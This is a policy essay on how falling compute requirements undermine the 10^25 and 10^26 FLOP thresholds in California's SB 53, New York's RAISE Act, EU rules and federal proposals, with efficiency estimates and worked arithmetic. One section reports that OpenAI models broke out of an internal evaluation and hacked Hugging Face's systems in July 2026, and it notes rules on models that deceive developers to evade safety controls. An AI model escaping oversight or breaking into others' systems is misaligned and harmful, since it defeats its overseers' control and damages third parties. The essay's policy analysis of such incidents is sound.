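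T(t) = T0 ÷ g^t

The time for a tenfold fall is ln 10 ÷ ln g. For four rates from the published range, this gives:

| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the requirement to halve | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Requirement after two years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16x | 3 months | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
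| 60x | 2 months | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The same rates can express how much a new training run is worth in older terms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year:

effective compute = C × g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can produce the same capability as a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Heim and Koessler estimated that developers also use four times as much training compute each year. If both trends continue, the effective compute of the largest models grows twelvefold a year.

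Uranium enrichment has improved much more slowly than AI training. Switching from gaseous diffusion to modern centrifuges cut the electricity needed per unit of separative work about fiftyfold over several decades. At 6x a year, AI training would achieve the same gain in a little over two years.

The drift formula assumes that g is the same every year and for every size of model. Neither assumption is safe.

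### About 3x a year, measured by loss

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the most widely used estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, each giving a model's loss, or prediction error, on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. They fitted equations in which the loss depends on the model's size, the amount of training data and the year. They attributed the effect of the year, after allowing for the other two, to better algorithms.

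"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3), which later papers usually round to 3.

Researchers could compare a small model from 2012 with a large one from 2023 because loss can be measured in the same way on both. Loss measures only prediction, which is its main weakness as a measure of progress. A developer that teaches a finished model to solve mathematics problems may make it far more useful without lowering its loss. The estimate also has a statistical problem because developers usually introduced new methods in larger models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the methods from the effect of size.

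### About 6x a year, measured by benchmarks

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, come closer to measuring what a model can do. But most become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. The researchers work at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that

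score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have scores on several benchmarks, so a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fitted capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

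To separate better algorithms from more compute, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in one generation shared the same data and algorithms. The average was 0.168. With that value, they could calculate b for any model whose compute they knew. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

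exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A rough check supports the central figure. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Subtracting 0.297 for better algorithms leaves about 0.25 for additional compute. By the same equation, that gain requires 4.5 times as much compute each year, which is close to the fourfold growth Heim and Koessler estimate.

The uncertainty is nevertheless very large, mainly because each estimate of k depends on four models:

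| Llama generation used to estimate k | Yearly gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 4x | 1–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 20x | 7–50x |

A gain of 1x would mean no progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. When they repeated the calculation for the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

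### 16x to 60x a year for developers who catch up

Matching an existing model is easier than getting there first, because the developer knows the result is possible and can often study published methods or train on the first model's answers. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, tried to measure this "catch-up" progress. He fixed a score on a combined benchmark index and, among models from 2023 to 2025, identified each one that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. The slope of a line fitted through those models shows how quickly the compute requirement fell.

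He repeated this for different scores. The slopes at scores of 30, 35 and 40 were 1.22, 1.41 and 1.22 powers of ten a year, or about 17x, 26x and 17x. The median over all the scores he used was about 16x, while an average that weighted the scores by judgement was about 60x. Because these two summaries of the same data differ so much, the highest figure is weak evidence.

A commenter on Scher's post found 16x to 26x reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score but thought it overstated real algorithmic progress. Developers may tune later models to do well on known benchmarks, and the questions leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to have been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The commenter still considered 3x too low for catch-up progress, because an estimate based on pretraining leaves out distillation and later training.

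Much of the disagreement between the three estimates comes from what they measure:

| | About 3x | About 6x | 16x to 60x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | Loss on standard texts | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | Score on a benchmark index |
| Models that set the rate | Language models of 2012–2023 | The most capable models at each date | The models that reached a fixed score with the least compute |
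| Gains from training after pretraining | Left out | Included | Included |
| Distilled models | Not a major factor in these years | Excluded | Included |

The drift formula depends on how much compute a fixed capability takes at a later date, which is what Scher tried to estimate. His method therefore fits the formula best, although his data are the most exposed to benchmark tuning. The 3x rate is based on better data, but it describes an earlier period and a narrower kind of progress. For a capability that benchmarks can measure, a rate above 3x seems likely, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

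### Gains that appear only at large scale

All three rates are averages that may hide a difference between large and small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for this difference in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 (roughly 2.5x a year) from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, then trained small models with and without the important inventions of those years. The inventions they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Untested inventions added less than another tenfold, according to the published literature, so the combined gain was under a hundredfold.

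Gundlach and colleagues found most of the unexplained gain when they varied the size of the models. Before the transformer, many language models used the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as both received more compute. By extending this trend to the largest models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to the transformer.

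Suppose a new method saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but its advantage grows with the fourth root of compute. The old method would need ten times as much compute as the new one at 10^23 FLOP, and about 32 times as much at 10^25. A university group with little compute would therefore gain much less from the new method than a national laboratory with more, even if both adopted it on the same day.

Small developers may therefore benefit less than the headline rate suggests. This conclusion depends on extrapolating from experiments with small models over many powers of ten. Most of the effect also comes from the switch to transformers, so the conclusion applies less to the years since 2023, when nearly everyone already used them. Ho and colleagues also thought that requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this and assumed a single rate.

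Researchers can still discover a method at small scale even if its benefits appear at large scale. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, according to Barnett's 2025 paper. This is about a millionth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. About half of the 36 inventions in his catalogue needed no more compute than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He counted only experiments that appeared in the papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and later tests on large models. Among the inventions that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, which may make future discoveries harder for small groups.

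### DeepSeek-V3 beside earlier models

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is one of the best-documented cases of a capable model with a small training total. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

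about a third of the European threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, from five months earlier, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or between eleven and twelve times as much. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge (88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 88.6% for Llama). DeepSeek-V3 did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 59.1% against 51.1%.

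Algorithmic efficiency didn't improve elevenfold in the five months between July and December. That would be a rate of more than 300x a year, far above any published estimate. Much of the gap came from the difference between two model designs that were both available in 2024, mixture-of-experts and the one Meta chose, which sends every token through all 405 billion parameters. Meta considered its choice more stable to train. Most of DeepSeek's methods also came from elsewhere. Of the 17 inventions that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, the company had developed five, and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

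GPT-4 is a better starting point because it was the most capable model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. It led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, according to Epoch's *GPT-4 longest ECI lead*. Pistillo and colleagues use an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for its training compute, which is 6.4 times DeepSeek-V3's total. If the two models are equally capable, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.9 a year over the 21 months between their releases.

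However, 2.9x a year is too low, because DeepSeek-V3 is more capable than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek described the model as comparable to GPT-4o, which Ho and colleagues place 0.17 units above GPT-4. With unchanged methods, that improvement would take about 2.75 times as much compute. Including this factor, the gain is about 17.5-fold in 21 months, or roughly 5x a year. This is close to their central estimate, though it relies on their value of k and an outside guess about GPT-4's compute.

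DeepSeek's total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP also excludes the compute used to develop its R1 series of reasoning models. After pretraining, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on answers from those models.

### Reinforcement learning and the case of GPT-5

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a test. A computer scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters so that successful ones become more likely. From 2024, developers used this method much more heavily, to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

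The method can raise capability without a matching increase in training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (2025). Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, a gain that would require about 28 times as much compute with unchanged methods.

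Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller total to OpenAI's emphasis on training after pretraining. New techniques for this stage let OpenAI outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, but they probably weren't mature enough to apply to a model of GPT-4.5's size, and waiting would have delayed OpenAI in a competitive market. Epoch AI expected the company's next main model to use more compute again. On this account, GPT-5 was a temporary exception to the growth of training runs, and developers could later combine the new techniques with larger runs.

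It is hard to determine how much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several trend lines on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit used separate trends for models with and without reasoning training. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built by Epoch AI from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Developers were also letting models use more compute per answer in the same months, so the trend lines can't separate the effect of that compute from the effect of reinforcement learning.

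*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the same period that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. Companies had found a new way to improve their models without increasing their compute costs any faster than before. The writer's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027.

### Inference compute

Reasoning models also use more operations each time they run. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly forty times as much. Neither figure counts towards a threshold on training compute.

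A small model that reasons for longer can therefore match a larger one that answers immediately. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, scores 2.16 at its high setting, slightly above the much larger GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Total training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to reason when it answers, so a regulator who knew only that total would rank the two models in the wrong order.

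Unlike a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability added by extra inference compute lasts only as long as somebody pays for the operations. A thousand users who each want long reasoning need far more chips than one user does, while the benefit of a better-trained model is available for every answer. The two kinds of gain can look the same on a benchmark.

### Distillation

Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also weakens the link between compute and capability. The smaller model learns from worked examples of skills instead of having to extract those skills from a vast and uneven collection of raw text, and the compute used to produce the examples counts towards the stronger model's total.

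DeepSeek tested how much this helps in its January 2025 report on R1. It trained one copy of an openly available 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger models. That copy solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for another copy trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

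The examples required little training compute. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, a pass through all of them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20

This is less than a ten-thousandth of 10^25 FLOP. Distillation still requires a stronger model to exist first, so it mainly helps developers who are catching up. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute in a model's final training run is a poor guide to its capability if most of the useful work happened outside that run.

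### New measurements in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented figures for the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not refined further, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are given as log-perplexity, another name for loss. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, assuming natural logarithms.

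| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that solved open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The decline was uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, and that a steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. Over roughly the first of these periods, Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale shows a rise of 1.05 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which would have required about 500 times GPT-4's compute with unchanged methods. A measure based on loss would have missed almost all the progress at OpenAI that benchmarks recorded in those years.

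OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and only in small part to AI systems that help with the research. It didn't publish each model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more efficient methods rather than larger training runs, and can't calculate a new value of g.

They also have reasons to be careful with the curve itself. OpenAI tested the models on its internal program code, so the figures are weaker evidence about other kinds of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected figure would understate progress. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspected that the curve's shape resulted from the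 measurement. Microsoft, which uses the same tokenizer, tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on development limits based partly on perplexity. Such a limit wouldn't need adjusting when pretraining became more efficient, because it would apply to the result of pretraining rather than the operations used. But Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's capability without improving its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed much of the progress up to late 2025.

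Another measurement appeared the same month, after METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's finding that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but with considerable uncertainty.

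The finding is evidence against the forecast of a slowdown in 2026, at least at one company, and it suggests that algorithmic efficiency may be improving faster than the older estimates indicate. It doesn't give a rate, because benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and inference compute. Anthropic gave METR historical data on efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the public report. A regulator relying on public sources in late 2026 would still have to choose a value of g from estimates that end in 2025.

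## The 10^26 laws and the models trained below the line (2025–2026)

California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws for AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's since-revoked executive order. Forecasters expect many more models to cross it within a few years, but a fixed threshold can still miss important ones. According to a co-founder of Anthropic, most of the models that the company released in 2026 stayed below 10^26, including some at the frontier.

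### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he had vetoed SB 1047. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage risks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the definitions that decide who must comply:

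- A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve as the basis for many products) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and give staff a way to raise concerns. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of models. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

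Cheaper chips would have gradually weakened the cost condition in SB 1047. They don't reduce a company's revenue, but revenue measures a company's ability to bear the duties rather than the danger of its models.

Legislators added the revenue condition during the bill's passage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. Legislators then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

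The same changes made the definition harder to update. An earlier version let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Now the California Department of Technology recommends updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), but only the legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The law tells the department to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because they depend on the developer's records.

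California's lawmakers knew that the threshold might miss dangerous models. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might call for further legislation, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Experts commissioned by Newsom had recommended in June 2025 that the state also consider a model's capabilities and its number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, but the legislature chose a simpler test.

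### New York, Illinois and the European count

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold of 10^26. Both states followed California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

New York's legislature had at first tried to cover distilled models too. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That condition would have left out distillations as cheap as that of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which took less than 10^21 FLOP by the estimate in the previous section. That much compute would have cost under $1,000 at the chip prices Jack Clark assumed in 2024.

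In Europe, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. A provider that estimates its total from its hardware multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they reached. For 10,000 chips that run for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, this gives

10,000 × (5.2 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

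or about twice the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP without having made an unacceptable estimate.

The European total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which is material that a model produces for use in training. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. In the DeepSeek example, generating the 800,000 worked examples with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Together with the distillation, that comes to about a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Nearly all of the distilled model's total compute comes from pretraining the openly available model that DeepSeek started from.

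Under the Commission's general guide, a company that modifies another company's model also takes over the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Far smaller amounts of further training can make a large difference to a model's abilities, so this rule also depends on compute remaining a reasonable proxy for them.

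### How many models will cross the thresholds

In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published the forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes according to historical patterns. They estimated that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range.

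They expected each year to add more models than the year before. The largest training runs keep growing, and other developers soon reach totals that only the leaders could reach a few years earlier. That amount of compute becomes common, as happened with the computers covered by American export limits.

Epoch AI projected from its data on notable models that about 30 would have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first model it estimated to have passed that threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI warned that such projections probably understate the total as a threshold falls further behind the largest models, because smaller models attract less attention and developers document fewer of them.

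Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number that a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for. However, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered once the largest run exceeded 10^27, even if the model had become no safer.

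The number of covered models matters less if the heaviest duties fall on companies rather than on each model. Under SB 53, a large developer needs only one framework, however many frontier models it has, and the revenue test exempts small firms from that duty. In the EU, providers must notify the Commission of each model above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the provider's revenue. A forecast of 300 models is therefore a bigger problem for European regulators than for Californian ones.

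### Claude models below 10^26

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these were at the frontier. If he is right, a law that defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes some models that are at the frontier.

His claim has a precedent. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). The company added that its future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but a model can be several times larger than its predecessor and still fall short of 10^26.

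McCandlish gave no totals for the models and didn't explain how he had counted, so outsiders can't check the claim. The counting method matters for models near the threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model is below the threshold when only pretraining is counted, but above it, at 1.1 × 10^26, under SB 53's definition.

Anthropic also has an interest, since it had already proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. But the disclosure implies that some of California's duties don't apply to most of Anthropic's recent models, which a company would have little reason to invent. The disclosure also fits other evidence. At the slowest published rate of efficiency gain, threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have taken about 9 × 10^24 when SB 53 took effect.

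A developer's duties under the law depend on what else it has trained. A company with at least one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer and must publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so the company can choose whether to publish one for a smaller model. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 has no duties under the law, even if its best model performs as well as a competitor's frontier model.

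Gaps in SB 53's coverage also limit what the state learns. Singer and colleagues explain that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, on which lawmakers can base later rules. They list the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. If efficient models stay outside the law, officials will see fewer reports about the trend that makes the threshold outdated.

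### The Hugging Face attack and California's November report

Even when a model meets the compute threshold, its developer may not have to report a serious incident involving it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it covers those that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The law also covers some cases in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs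 much less than $1 billion can easily fall outside these rules.

Newsom ordered a review on 18 September. He asked for recommendations to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to losses of control "such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). Four experts advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which he released on 18 November. McCandlish wrote that the report found the existing law did not cover such incidents.

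Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which would give California much stronger powers. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training as well as before release. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

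Some of the recommendations also concern the law's scope. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, welcomed the idea that a company should count as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws". The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collected these reactions and one from Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to move quickly with the legislature to make such standards law.

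Letting research spending alone qualify a company as a large developer would close a gap in SB 53's revenue test. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors may train a very large model before it sells anything, and during that time it avoids the duties reserved for large developers. But if the law keeps 10^26 in its definition of a frontier developer, a spending test wouldn't cover a company whose models all stay below that total.

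The experts also proposed that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Training compute is counted for a single model, but a company can also use large amounts of compute to run AI systems that conduct experiments and write code for many future models. That compute may not count toward any model's training total. If AI research increasingly depends on such systems, the disclosures could help officials notice faster progress even when individual training runs don't grow.

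Other proposals would cut the time to report a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that companies must report. These changes would address the Hugging Face problem more directly than a lower compute threshold. If the law still required an incident to involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, a similar attack would remain equally hard to classify whether the model was trained with 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

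### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic set out its own proposal in June 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends that federal rules cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the conditions at least once a year. Anthropic expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says it may eventually make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities.

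The lower threshold would offset some of the drift since 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, so even the new threshold would be about three times too high to cover it. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would only slightly more than double the number of models covered at the end of 2028.

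Amodei renewed Anthropic's call for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded the same day that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he pointed out that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller competitors and might gain an advantage over them.

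Sacks is right that 10^25 is low by the standards of 2026. On Clark's assumptions, renting the chips for a 10^25 training run cost roughly $10 million to $21 million in early 2024, and it would cost less than half as much by late 2026 if prices continued to fall at the rate Heim and Koessler cite. A threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would therefore cover many firms that aren't leading developers.

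But Anthropic's proposal also exempts companies whose research spending and AI revenue are both below set thresholds. A start-up's $10 million training run would reach only 1% of the $1 billion threshold for research spending, so the start-up would have no duties unless its total research spending or AI revenue was far larger. The direct burden would fall on big companies, including Anthropic, so the proposal is unlikely to protect them from small competitors. Sacks's objection applies better to the European law, which gives every provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP the same basic duties, regardless of revenue.

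Some of his concern could still apply even with the size condition. Large developers may pass on the costs of testing to the smaller firms that pay to use their models. Congress could also remove or lower the size condition later while keeping the 10^25 threshold. Nobody has published an estimate of how large these effects would be.

McCandlish's disclosure weakens the other half of the argument. If some frontier Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, they used less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks associates with leading models. Both McCandlish and Sacks could be right, because companies use different designs and training methods. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took over eleven times as much compute as the similarly capable DeepSeek-V3. A threshold near the largest training runs might therefore miss companies that use compute more efficiently.

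A lower compute threshold wouldn't settle which incidents companies must report. Anthropic's June definition covers the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) even if nobody is hurt, as well as certain kinds of deception. But it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic published the definition a month before the Hugging Face attack, which may not have qualified under its loss-of-control clause or California's.

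### Alternatives in Washington

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law and add a power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

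Money has some advantages over training compute as a way to select companies for licensing. Accountants already audit a company's income and expenses, and the totals include failed experiments, automated research and other work that the final model's compute leaves out. Better algorithms also don't automatically reduce a company's spending, because developers have so far used such gains to build more capable models. But spending is an even weaker indicator than compute of what a particular model can do. A small team that distils a strong model cheaply would never come close to the licensing thresholds.

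The power to revise such thresholds is also disputed. Mowshowitz describes an early AI-generated analysis of the bill containing an objection to the regulator's ability to move them. Critics feared that a future government could use this power against openly available models. California avoided the problem by taking the same kind of power away from its Attorney General, but it now needs a new law whenever the definition becomes outdated.

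The original FRONTIER Act would also have permanently overridden state rules, which Mowshowitz was reluctant to accept without much stronger federal duties in return. Trahan released an updated version in November that, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

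The White House has taken a different approach to defining which models are covered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that President Trump's administration spent 2025 trying to remove regulations it considered a burden on innovation, and that he signed an order on a national policy framework in December. States continued to pass their own laws. On 1 June 2026 the White House issued another executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) places it in the same week as OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. The June order reportedly leaves the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to define which models it covers.

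An official with access to secret intelligence could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, and could cover a model trained with relatively little compute. But a developer might not know before training whether the order would apply, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether the official had treated companies consistently. Both sides can predict how a published number will apply, and can dispute it.

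Anthropic's more recent proposals base the most serious decisions on capabilities. Under the rules Amodei published on 30 November, authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself planned to try a 14-day wait.

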